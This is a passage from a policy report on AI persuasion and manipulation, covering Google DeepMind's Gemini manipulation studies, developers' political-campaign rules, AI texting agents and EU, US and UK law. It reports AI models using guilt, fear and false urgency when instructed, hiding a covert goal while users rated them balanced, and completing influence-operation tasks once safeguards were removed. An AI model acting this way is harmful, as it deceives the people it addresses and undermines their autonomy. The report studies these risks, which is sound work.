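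Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in five of 12. Indians were more likely to sign up or pay in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became more certain of their opinions. In the policy studies, Americans were more likely than Britons to become more certain of their opinions and to donate.

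However, these comparisons combine all three groups, including people who only read cards, so they show how readily participants in each country changed their minds or took action, but not how much the AI added. The policies and funds also differed between India and the other two countries. To find out whether Gemini is more manipulative in India than in Britain, the researchers would have to calculate the difference between the AI's effect and the cards' effect in each country, then compare the two differences.

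### Why more guilt and fear did not change more minds

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) from how much people's beliefs or behaviour change (efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another model search Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and blaming an out-group.

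The search found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies when the prompt called for manipulation and in 8.8% when it did not. But the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46% to 49% with the instruction.

One likely reason is that both versions spent most of the conversation making arguments. Even when told to manipulate, Gemini used none of the eight techniques in about 70% of its replies. If factual claims account for most of the persuasion, as the British experiments by Hackenburg's team suggest, adding an appeal to guilt may make little difference.

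Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the AI disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. If a model used all these techniques more, the gains and losses might cancel out. But these are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

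Errors in the search could also hide a real link. The model that did the search was 95% accurate on clear examples, but it matched ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Experts who reviewed a small sample agreed with it only slightly more often than chance. These errors don't affect the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups, because that comparison depends on the prompts people's AI received, not on the count of techniques.

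The finding applies only to public policy, because the researchers had checked the search method only on policy conversations. They did not count the techniques Gemini used in health conversations, where the instruction to manipulate had its largest effect.

A developer needs to test both for manipulative techniques and for changed minds. If it tested only for techniques, it would conclude that the instructed version was more than three times as bad, even though the two versions were nearly the same at changing minds. With only the test for changed minds, it might decide that a model which makes people feel guilty is harmless, but Akbulut and colleagues argue that a guilt trip wrongs the person even when it fails.

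Testing can't rely on users to report manipulation. In the policy studies, the AI argued for one side both when it was told to manipulate people and when it had only a covert goal. People still gave it an average of 3.5 out of 5 in the first case and 3.7 in the second for offering "a balanced and objective perspective."

Searching transcripts takes little enough effort to repeat for every new model, but a study of this kind takes thousands of people. Simulated users would be easier to study, but they received manipulative replies much more often than real participants did, in 64.5% of replies with the instruction and 22.3% without it. Developers could reasonably search transcripts for every model and run human studies in the areas where clients plan to use it, because results from finance would have been a poor guide to health. They could also tell participants about the covert goal and then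 ask whether they accept how the AI influenced them. The answers would be better evidence about autonomy than a change on a 100-point scale.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

Most people who consult an assistant are not talking to a model with a covert goal. In Google DeepMind's simulated conversations, a version of Gemini told simply to help the person decide used manipulative techniques in 1.9% of its replies. That looks very different from the result in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), which found persuasive techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies that models wrote without any instruction to persuade.

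The two figures differ so much because they measure different things. Poungpeth and co-authors looked for 40 techniques, including logical argument, encouragement and evidence. Logical argument was the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies. By this standard, almost any useful answer to a request for advice counts as persuasive, so the result doesn't mean that assistants manipulate nearly everyone who uses them.

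The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. They simulated 6,000 conversations using five models, told the model to persuade in some of them, and varied the user's manner from argumentative to distressed. The techniques the models used varied little with the user's manner but considerably with the subject. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall.

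About a third of replies used framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out. Framing is the technique most relevant to sponsored advice, because a shopper or voter can't easily see what an answer has played down. The study did not test whether the framing was misleading, and it had no real users, so it could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

Of 372 popular human comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained a listed technique. These comments relied more on negative emotion and personal experience than the AI's answers did, and much less on logical argument. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why people see AI as objective. Someone who has learned to distrust emotional pressure would find little of it in the AI's answers, even when a client had chosen which facts to include.

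Models rarely refuse when a client asks them to argue for a political position. In the first experiment on college fees and the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues found that the models accepted the persuasive task in every conversation. In the second, Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead. These were ordinary political arguments, which people have good reasons to ask for, such as preparing for a debate. A model that refused them all would be much less useful. Because models rarely refuse, limits on political persuasion depend mostly on the rules developers set for clients and whether developers enforce them.

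### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules came to differ

Before the 2024 American elections, OpenAI and Anthropic barred campaigns from using their models. OpenAI said it was still studying how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion, and would not allow applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more. Anthropic set out a similar ban in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024).

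OpenAI has kept its ban and now describes it in detail. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits anyone from using its services to produce campaign messages at scale, automate their delivery, choose which voter gets which message or run a chatbot that talks to voters. Having a person review each message does not make it acceptable. Campaigns may use the models for internal memos, budgets and speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI has changed its stated reason for the limits, and now says they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt.

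Anthropic has loosened its rules. After users complained that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced it with narrower prohibitions on deception, election disruption and voter targeting. According to the tracking service ConductAtlas, the current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms. Its election rules no longer mention targeting, but they prohibit false information about candidates or voting, and mass messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. Other rules in the policy forbid clients to conceal who sponsors political content and require public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

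For commercial persuasion, Anthropic's policy prohibits "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" that distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. It also prohibits software that infers a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A qualified human must review any personalised recommendation of a specific investment product before the customer receives it. If Mara's savings bond counts as an investment product, her bank could not have used Claude to recommend it automatically at 11.40 at night. Unlike the European rule on inferring emotions, Anthropic's is not limited to biometric data, so it could also cover the bank's guess that she was anxious. The bank might reply that she had agreed to its analysis of her data, which the policy allows in some cases.

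Neither company's rules on campaigns would have helped Mara. But OpenAI restricts using its tools to profile people or infer sensitive attributes, and that restriction could cover some of what the bank did.

OpenAI also describes how its models should behave in its *Model Spec* (2025), which applies to ChatGPT and to the models that other businesses build on. The document includes a commitment against large-scale manipulation and the undermining of human autonomy. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, according to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

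In a persuasive conversation, however, the client wants a vote or a sale, while the person addressed wants to choose well. Faithfulness to intent alone does not settle whose wishes come first, though honesty and human agency are both reasons to tell the person addressed what she would want to know. In practice, GPT models took the client's side whenever Chen's team asked them to.

### The Wisconsin texts under today's rules

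The texting agents used in the 2026 campaigns provide a practical test of these policies. Javaid does not name the models they run on, so readers cannot tell from that report whether a particular vendor has broken a developer's rules. But it is fairly clear how the rules affect such a product.

| Use by a campaign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a speech for the candidate | Allowed | Allowed |
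| An agent that texts voters and says it is an AI working for the campaign | Prohibited | Allowed, if it is truthful and not manipulative |
| The same agent, posing as a volunteer | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI-written texts for each voter, which a volunteer checks and sends | Prohibited | Not specifically prohibited |
| Choosing which voters get which message | Prohibited | No longer specifically prohibited |

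Defend Our Courts would have broken these rules if it had run its Wisconsin agent on an OpenAI model. Anthropic's current policy would probably have allowed the agent, provided that the term "virtual assistant" made it clear enough to voters that they were talking to an AI. IONCandidate is a harder case because it writes in the candidate's own voice. Anthropic prohibits messages that falsely appear to come from a real candidate, but a candidate who hires the vendor has presumably approved the impersonation, in which case the main requirement would be to disclose the use of AI.

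OpenAI's approach is easier to apply because a reviewer who finds an agent texting thousands of voters for a candidate doesn't have to decide whether its messages were manipulative. But the ban also stops an honest agent from telling voters in their own language where a candidate stands. Anthropic's approach allows that agent, but someone then has to judge whether a message about a dark bus stop impairs a voter's decision. The disagreement among philosophers and among DeepMind's raters suggests that reviewers would often disagree too.

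Both companies say they monitor use and can suspend accounts. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated detection and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. A campaign's texting agent should be fairly easy to spot, because its system prompt is likely to name the candidate and instruct it to ask for votes. Neither company's midterm announcement includes the number of campaign accounts it has closed, which would help outsiders judge how strictly it applies its rules.

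A campaign that OpenAI turns away can go to Anthropic. It can also download an open model, such as the small Llama model in the British study, and run it where no developer can monitor the conversations. Developers' rules can therefore keep campaigns off the most capable commercial models, but can't stop them from using AI to text voters.

The other midterm safeguards were mostly about accuracy and neutrality. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes voting information compiled with state and local officials, live vote counts from the Associated Press and a ban on political adverts "this cycle". In it, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT should not manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them in a particular direction. Anthropic directed people to a nonpartisan voting guide and tested whether Claude treats opposing political views with equal care. These measures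 help voters who ask a general assistant for advice, but they don't cover a model that a client has told to take sides.

Anthropic also tested how Claude responds to 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, its current models at the time, responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. But the test measures whether Claude follows Anthropic's rules, which allow persuasion. Writing campaign content counted as legitimate, so a model could earn a perfect score while arguing a candidate's case as persuasively as possible.

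### Whether persuasion is a danger to test for

Large developers also publish risk frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they check for before releasing a model and the precautions they would take. OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion, but Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. It would instead rely on its limits on using its models for campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

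There is a reasonable case for focusing on how people use a model after release rather than testing how persuasive it is beforehand. Whether persuasion does harm depends largely on who uses it and for what, which a company can see only once the model is in use. A test before release would also find that most new models are persuasive, without showing what to do about it. Estimates for texting campaigns suggest that low reply rates limit these campaigns more than the AI's skill does.

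Monitoring can show that a client has asked for emotional pressure, but not whether people changed their minds or why. OpenAI's limits on campaigning do not apply to shops, banks or companion apps, where people may spend far longer talking to an AI than they would with a campaign. A test before release could reveal that a model becomes much more effective when told to manipulate people about their health, as Gemini did, while developers still have time to change its training.

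Google has continued to test for manipulation and included results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro (a summary published with the model) and in the report required by its own risk framework. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers also covers harmful manipulation.

Anthropic has tested its models in simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, with fake personas and fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. The company also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but when the safeguards were removed, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half. A model could pass these tests and still fail DeepMind's, or the reverse, because Anthropic's concern a client who lies to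 the public on a large scale and DeepMind's concern what happens to one person in one conversation.

These companies chose their own tests and which results to publish. Akbulut and colleagues have released their study materials, so a university or regulator could run the same conversations on models from several developers. Chen's team compared seven models from four companies and rated the strategies they used, but did not include DeepMind's eight manipulative techniques. Counting those techniques too would show whether the most persuasive models are also the most manipulative.

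### Objections from inside the trade

Some political texting companies don't want AI to talk to voters at all. Josh Justice, whose firm Peerly provides software for people to send texts, accepts AI for analysing data or guiding volunteers. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, told Javaid that the risks of letting AI talk to voters outweigh the benefits. A chatbot might give false information, or a voter might provoke it into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

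Rifkin, like Justice, sells the human alternative. These objections are mostly about the risk of embarrassing the candidate. A more reliable chatbot would resolve them without being less manipulative.

Vendors who defend AI texting describe it as a service to voters. Aaron Sheeks, the chief executive of aKillion, says the aim is "to put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". Tom Carroll of Convos calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", and Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says campaigns have never listened to so many people. They are partly right, because a voter who asks about tax gets an answer about tax instead of a slogan. But a human volunteer can refuse a bad script, and campaigns also learn how to persuade voters by listening to them.

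Several professional codes restrict deception. The Public Relations Society of America tells its members to reveal who sponsors the causes they represent. The International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code requires marketing to be recognisable as marketing. The American Association of Political Consultants has members promise to avoid false or misleading attacks on opponents, and in 2023 its board condemned deceptive AI-generated content in campaigns.

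These rules cover hidden sponsors and lies, and an assistant that passes off paid advice as its own would break them. They do less to protect a voter who gets a truthful, labelled message about a dark bus stop late at night. They also bind only people who belong to the association or agree to follow the code, which may not include software start-ups.

A vendor that wanted to go further could let outsiders check its conduct. Convos, for example, could publish the system prompt for each campaign and give independent researchers a random sample of conversations with names and numbers removed. Campaigns might object to showing rivals their tactics, but the vendor could wait until the day after the election to release this material.

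## Laws against manipulation in marketing

A law binds every seller, whereas developers' rules and professional codes are voluntary. A law can also give a regulator access to records that customers never see. The European Union's AI Act explicitly bans manipulative AI, and the ban covers shops and banks as well as developers.

### What a European regulator has to prove

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities with the same actual or likely harm. Both rules apply to companies that use such systems as well as those that supply them. Companies that break either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies,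 whichever is lower).

Under point (a), the regulator must identify a technique. A subliminal one works below conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for anyone to notice. Any other technique must be "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices include systems that pick up manipulative behaviour in training without anyone planning it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. On the Commission's reading, Mara's bank could not defend itself by showing that its software settled on 11.40 at night by trial and error. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so manipulation need not be hidden under the Act, although Susser and colleagues hold that it must be.

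The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The preamble adds that common, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

Even then, the practice is legal unless it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it builds up over time.

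Under point (b), the regulator must show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The regulator does not have to show a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, but distorted behaviour and significant harm remain part of the test.

### A sad customer and six jackets

Suppose a clothes shop in Lyon has an AI companion that remembers earlier chats. In November a customer called Claire tells it that her boyfriend has left her. It starts writing to her on Sunday evenings, when her messages are gloomiest, to say that she deserves to feel wanted again. By March she has bought six jackets at €80 each. She earns a good salary, and the shop would have taken back any of the jackets.

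| Part of the test | The case against the shop | The shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | It chose the words and the hour to suit her low mood | Encouraging customers is ordinary advertising |
| Distorted behaviour | She bought far more than she had before | Many people buy clothes after a break-up |
| Impaired decision | Sadness made her less able to judge whether she needed another jacket | She saw the price and the returns policy each time |
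| Significant harm | She spent €480 that she would otherwise have kept | She could afford it and chose to keep the jackets |

The shop's sales records could settle the second row. If its software sends some messages at random hours, the records will show how many extra purchases the Sunday timing produces. They would be less useful for the third row, because a rise in sales does not show how well customers could think.

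The case would probably fail on the fourth row, because few people would call €480 a significant loss for someone on a good salary. If the shop did the same to 100,000 customers, together they would spend €48 million, and a regulator could note that point (a) mentions harm to groups and that the guidelines take scale into account. It is still uncertain whether many small losses add up to a significant one. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

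Point (b) would not help Claire, because a break-up does not count as a social or economic situation. The guidelines exclude loneliness and other troubles that can happen to anyone from point (b), and leave their exploitation to point (a). Point (b) would also not help the widower whose companion app offered him voice calls two days after his wife's death.

The ban works much better against the payday lenders in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, where models promoted very expensive loans to a customer in financial distress. Under the guidelines, heavy debt can be an economic vulnerability, and a loan that deepens it can do serious damage. Article 5 therefore gives the most protection to people who belong to a recognised group and stand to lose a great deal, and the least against everyday selling, where a client can profit from a small loss to each of many people.

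Attachment to AI companions is also hard to regulate. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the drafters of Article 5 did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind. Dependency may take months to develop, so a provider that tests its companion for a week before release could miss it.

### Reading a mood from words or from a voice

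Claire's shop inferred how she felt, and the AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition. It prohibits employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Shops may do so, but the Act classes their systems as high-risk, so providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed those duties to December 2027. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers the revised timetable.

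Neither these rules nor the duty to notify people would protect Claire, because both apply only to inferences from biometric data. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rules cover software that detects distress from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes, but not software that detects it from what they type, such as "he left me on Friday".

The line was drawn there because scientists have long disputed whether faces and voices reliably reveal emotion, and because people can't easily control what their bodies reveal. Those concerns apply more to a camera in a shop than to a chat. But what people write to an AI partner often shows their state of mind more clearly than their faces would, and the client can use it to choose its next message within seconds.

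### The Code of Practice and the underlying model

Article 5 applies to finished systems such as the shop's assistant. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers the models these systems are built on. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess their most powerful models for four risks: "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

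The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A signatory must evaluate the model for this risk, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, take precautions and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

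OpenAI signed the Code months after it stopped assessing persuasion under its own framework before release. Anthropic and Google also signed, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies to assess serious risks, so a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The Code's main weakness for marketing is that it focuses on very large effects. A model could pass every test for mass manipulation and still be good at persuading unhappy people to buy jackets. The Code also covers only the most powerful models, which the Act normally identifies by a threshold of computing power used in training. The small Llama model that Hackenburg's team trained to be more persuasive falls far below that threshold.

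### What older European law already covers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which long predates the AI Act, prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by sellers. A practice falls under either prohibition only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but nobody has to prove that it caused harm. The Directive also requires sellers to disclose paid advertising in editorial content and payments for a higher place in search results, so shoppers already have some protection against hidden sponsorship.

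The legal standard of the "average consumer" is hard to apply to Claire's case, because the shop addressed its message to her alone. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, and might have ignored the Sunday messages. In 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can affect even the average consumer. The bank had offered customers loans and unrelated insurance together. The court held that this practice is not always unfair, but that a regulator who finds it unfair may require a pause between signing the two contracts if no milder measure would work. A similar pause would also let the widower decide about the voice calls when he was less overwhelmed.

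Data protection law lets people object to the use of their personal data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Claire could use this right, but only if she realised that the shop was using her break-up to sell her jackets. The law also gives special protection to data about health, religion, politics and a few other subjects, which would cover a diagnosis of depression but probably not heartbreak.

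The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this ban applies only to platforms and leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. It therefore doesn't apply to an online shop that sells only its own clothes, because such a shop is not a platform.

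*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the European Policy Centre, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that existing law already addresses the harms. Their argument is reasonable for outright deception but weaker for targeting by mood, because a regulator would have to combine a test written for average consumers with a data law that mostly doesn't cover what a seller may say.

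### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive with the *Digital Fairness Act*, COM(2026) 1100. According to its introductory memorandum, the older rules predate the "data and attention economy". The new Act would keep their substance and add a chapter on digital practices. Because it would be a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states and the Commission could enforce it.

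Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover every trader with an online interface, so the shop in Lyon could not avoid the ban by arguing that it is not a platform. A regulator would not have to show any harm. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš counts 62 entries on the accompanying list of practices that are always unfair. Ten are deceptive designs, or "dark patterns", such as making a product seem scarce or presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add more designs to the list without passing a new law.

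Article 10 less clearly covers what an AI partner says. Its wording suits buttons and menus, which stay the same while an inspector examines them, but the shop's AI writes a new message for each customer. A regulator could reasonably argue that a shop "operates" a chat interface by generating the messages in it. A court would then have to decide whether "you deserve to feel wanted again" manipulates people, and its answer would depend on which of the four definitions of manipulation discussed earlier it applied.

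### Who counts as vulnerable

When a practice is likely to affect an especially vulnerable group, a regulator can judge it by its effect on a typical member of that group instead of on the average consumer. The 2005 Directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as reasons for vulnerability. Article 5(3) of the new proposal covers age, credulity, disability and any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to affect the person's ability to judge an offer.

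Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), takes a gloomier view in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She argues that money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

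Both readings are defensible because the answer depends on which earlier text the proposal is compared with. Its wording is broader than the old Directive's definition of vulnerability, which did not mention misfortune. But it is stricter than the Commission's 2021 guidance, which treated the old list as incomplete and accepted that vulnerability can depend on the situation, without requiring that the situation be grave. Replacing "infirmity" with "disability" could also exclude people with temporary mental health problems.

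The widower would very probably qualify under the new wording, since his wife's death is a specific and grave misfortune. Claire might also qualify. Mara probably would not, because a long-standing dread of poverty is neither a misfortune nor obviously grave enough, even though the bank used it. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, would question drawing these distinctions at all. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports her view that most people can be cheated online and that everyone is therefore at risk.

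### The ban that the Commission left out

The Commission had considered a rule aimed directly at emotional targeting. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the concerns in the public consultation included adverts that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states". The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog could not find such a ban in the proposal.

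Article 12 is much narrower. It would prohibit adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses specially protected data, such as data about health or religion. Ströbele Romero reports that a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model. The shop could therefore keep using Claire's break-up unless a regulator showed that its messages broke Article 10 or the general rules on unfairness.

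Article 13 would prohibit a trader from using profiling to set a personalised price, in a way reasonably likely to cause harm, when the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. It could apply if the companion app charged the widower £300 because he was grieving and charged everyone else £200. It would not apply if everyone paid £300 and the app merely chose to make him the offer on Tuesday night.

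Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it could also reward companies for not knowing. If a company used the detection methods of Nguyen and colleagues to help people who rely too heavily on its companion app, it would learn which users were vulnerable and have to follow a rule that a less careful rival could avoid. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by applying the rule to any company whose software acts on signs of vulnerability, even if its staff don't know what the software has found.

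### Off switches for adults

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act on 17 September. Both use the term "addictive design", which *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes had never before appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text. The KIDS Act would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". For adults, Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would mostly require companies to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. A draft described in the Chinese newspaper report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) also gave users the right to switch off AI that simulates a relationship to keep them talking.

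Domínguez de Olazábal objects that people would have to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said many adults enjoy the features, such as streaks that encourage people to exercise or learn a language. Among those who supported EU action in the consultation, 58% wanted consumers to opt in, although people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public.

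Virkkunen's example is a good reason to let adults have streaks, but an opt-in rule would also allow that. The default matters because most people never change it, which is why Thaler and Sunstein considered defaults so powerful. A better argument for the Commission is that opting in could be just as tiresome. Kim van Sparrentak, the Green member who will negotiate the Act for her group, fears that off switches will turn into another "stupid cookie banner". But cookie banners exist because a rule requires consent in advance, so companies could pester people to switch features on as easily as they could hide the off switch.

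An off switch works especially poorly for a companion app. The widower may want an AI that remembers his wife's name and asks how he slept, but object to one that begs him to stay when he says goodnight. If the only control removes the whole relationship, he has to accept the begging or lose the comfort. A ban on particular tactics, such as making people feel guilty for leaving, would serve him better. The proposal might allow such a ban, because it treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision that a trader can unfairly influence. Domínguez de Olazábal asks for the law to make clear that a company cannot defend a manipulative feature by saying that users can turn it off.

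The Commission estimates that the proposed rules would benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time, and cost businesses €678 million. The estimated benefit is about 20 times the cost, but it depends heavily on how much of people's screen time the Commission counts as lost and how much it values each hour.

### When a shopping agent has been paid

Article 26 would regulate software agents that can make contracts for a consumer, whether they belong to a shop or work independently. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers would choose at the start whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she had told it to buy without asking.

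The shopper could therefore let an agent that earns no commission order a coffee maker by itself, but one that does would have to stop and disclose its financial interest. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the impact assessment draws on, describes the aim as keeping AI agents from becoming "double agents".

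The rule gives less protection to a shopper whom the agent has already persuaded. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label on each one. A person who has just heard ten minutes of praise for a coffee maker will probably confirm the purchase. Article 26 seems to exclude assistants that only give advice, since it concerns software that can act with legal effect. It also seems to exclude financial services, so an agent could sell savings products without following the rule.

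The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the new rules in a case that affects much of the Union. National authorities could also impose fines, and in cross-border cases the maximum would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. These rules are not law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. They would apply only 12 months after entry into force, so even with a quick agreement in 2027 they would start in 2028.

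### American law on unfairness and companion chatbots

The United States has no federal law like Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

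This old test suits Claire's case better than the AI Act does on one point. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so the shop's €48 million would count as substantial harm. The statement also describes unfair sellers as taking advantage of an obstacle to "the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", which is close to a definition of manipulation. But under the statement, emotional harm alone is not normally enough, and the shop could argue that Claire could easily have avoided the loss by not buying the jackets.

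The FTC has acted against manipulative design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study, which can lead to enforcement but does not itself penalize anyone. The FTC also has less power to recover money since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could not use one of its main legal routes to win refunds.

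States have written more specific rules. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed this before passing it. Washington State's law, due to take effect in January 2027, goes further for minors by targeting manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a chatbot.

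Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to prohibiting emotional targeting. A chatbot may not advertise a product in conversation unless it clearly identifies the advert and discloses any sponsor. The company also may not use what people tell the chatbot to decide which products to advertise to them or how to present the adverts. If Claire had told a mental health chatbot in Utah about her break-up, the company could not have used it to sell her jackets, but the law does not protect what she tells a shop's assistant.

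American courts are also starting to decide whom shopping agents act for. Legal 500 describes an August 2026 ruling in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon's site for its users. The appeals court held, on the evidence before it, that under the federal computer fraud law, a user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling helps people use the agents they choose, but it does not settle whether an agent may favour a sponsor.

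### Mara's bank under British law

Mara paid for her savings bond in pounds, so British law is the most relevant to her. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025, a practice can be unfair without causing significant harm. As in the EU's Directive, the main test is whether the practice is likely to change a consumer's decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can itself decide that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

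Under the Act, people can be vulnerable because of their health, age, credulity or "the circumstances they are in", and the circumstances need not be grave. A regulator could therefore argue that a worried woman looking at her pension forecast at night belongs to a vulnerable group. That would be much harder to argue under the EU's proposed wording.

Banks must also comply with the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2023. It requires them to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help people pursue their financial aims. They must monitor the results and be able to show the regulator that customers are doing well. Mara's bank would have to explain why its software left out an account that paid 3.8% and allowed withdrawals, and why it wrote to an anxious customer shortly before midnight.

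Unlike Article 5, the Duty requires the bank to produce the evidence, which is an important advantage. But it covers only financial firms, and customers cannot sue a firm for breaking it. The rest of British retail, including Claire's shop if it moved to Leeds, has no comparable duty.

### China's rules on human-like AI

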